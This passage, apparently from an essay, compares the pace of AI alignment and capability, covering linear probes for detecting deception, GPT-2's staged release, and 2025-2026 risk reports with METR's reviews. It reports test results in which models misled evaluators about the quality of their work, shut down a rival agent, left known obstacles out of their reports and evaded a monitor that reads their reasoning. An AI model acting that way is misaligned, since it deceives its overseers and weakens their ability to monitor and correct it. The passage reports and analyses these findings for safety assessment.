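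Using labelled examples helps. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as it followed instructions to be honest or dishonest. In tests where the model deceived someone, the classifier separated deceptive from honest responses with scores of 0.96 to 0.999, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers still considered it too unreliable to use as a defence. Labels also bring back the original difficulty, since people can label only what they can check.

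The early results therefore show that a model's output can be a poor guide to the knowledge it has stored, but they don't show how to read that knowledge. A fair comparison of the pace of alignment and capability would have to measure honesty separately from knowledge.

### GPT-2's staged release

A developer that cannot measure a model's alignment can still delay its release. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use and released a much smaller version. It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May (first reported as 345 million), 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, to give researchers time to study each version before the next. In its August update, OpenAI wrote that findings from a partner, or misuse of the current version, could change the plan. According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers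 considered the policy a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

The nine months produced some useful work. OpenAI reported in November that

- people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May one,
- outside researchers could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies,
- a detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone,
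- it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI cited the small rise in score from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is flawed because comparing each version only with the one already public can make every increase look minor, even when the total is large. The score rose by 0.84 from May to November, with most of the increase coming by August.

OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models in the meantime, but it kept to its staged release schedule for GPT-2, mainly to provide a complete test case. A delay by one developer gives everyone time only if the others wait too. The evidence available in November 2019 indicated that the caution had been unnecessary, but nobody could have known that in February, and the detector would not have existed without the delay.

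The precautions taken with GPT-2 concerned what people might do with the model. They helped society prepare but did not make the model more truthful or better aligned.

### Risk assessments in 2025 and 2026

Developers now publish formal assessments of the risk that a misaligned model will cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated that risk as very low, but not fully negligible, for the company's models of summer 2025. The rating was still "very low" in February 2026 and rose to "low" in August, according to the Japanese trade publication ITmedia (*Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*). In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a rival agent. The test conditions were extreme, and the reported cases do not show how often a user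 would encounter such behaviour.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to an internal version of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

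Jurkovic and colleagues did a relatively light review and relied on Anthropic's report without investigating for themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Even so, the reviewers' reasoning matters more than their rating. If alignment had kept pace with capability, it should have been a reason to think the models safe, but the reviewers treated it as a minor one.

OpenAI's recent models show a similar pattern. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit obstacles they knew about from reports on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Zvi argues that unchanged scores mean alignment has lost ground, because models can more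 easily tell they are being tested as they improve. Even if the tests are sound, a model with the same score can do more harm when people trust it with longer tasks.

The faster AI progresses, the sooner limited capability will stop being a reason for low risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had much fuller access when it reviewed the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

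In a companion study, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that capabilities, as measured by well-specified tests, were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate, and critics question METR's independence because its access depends on the company. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the range at about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had no such estimate for alignment, only Anthropic's assessment of "low" and its own doubts about the methods behind that assessment.
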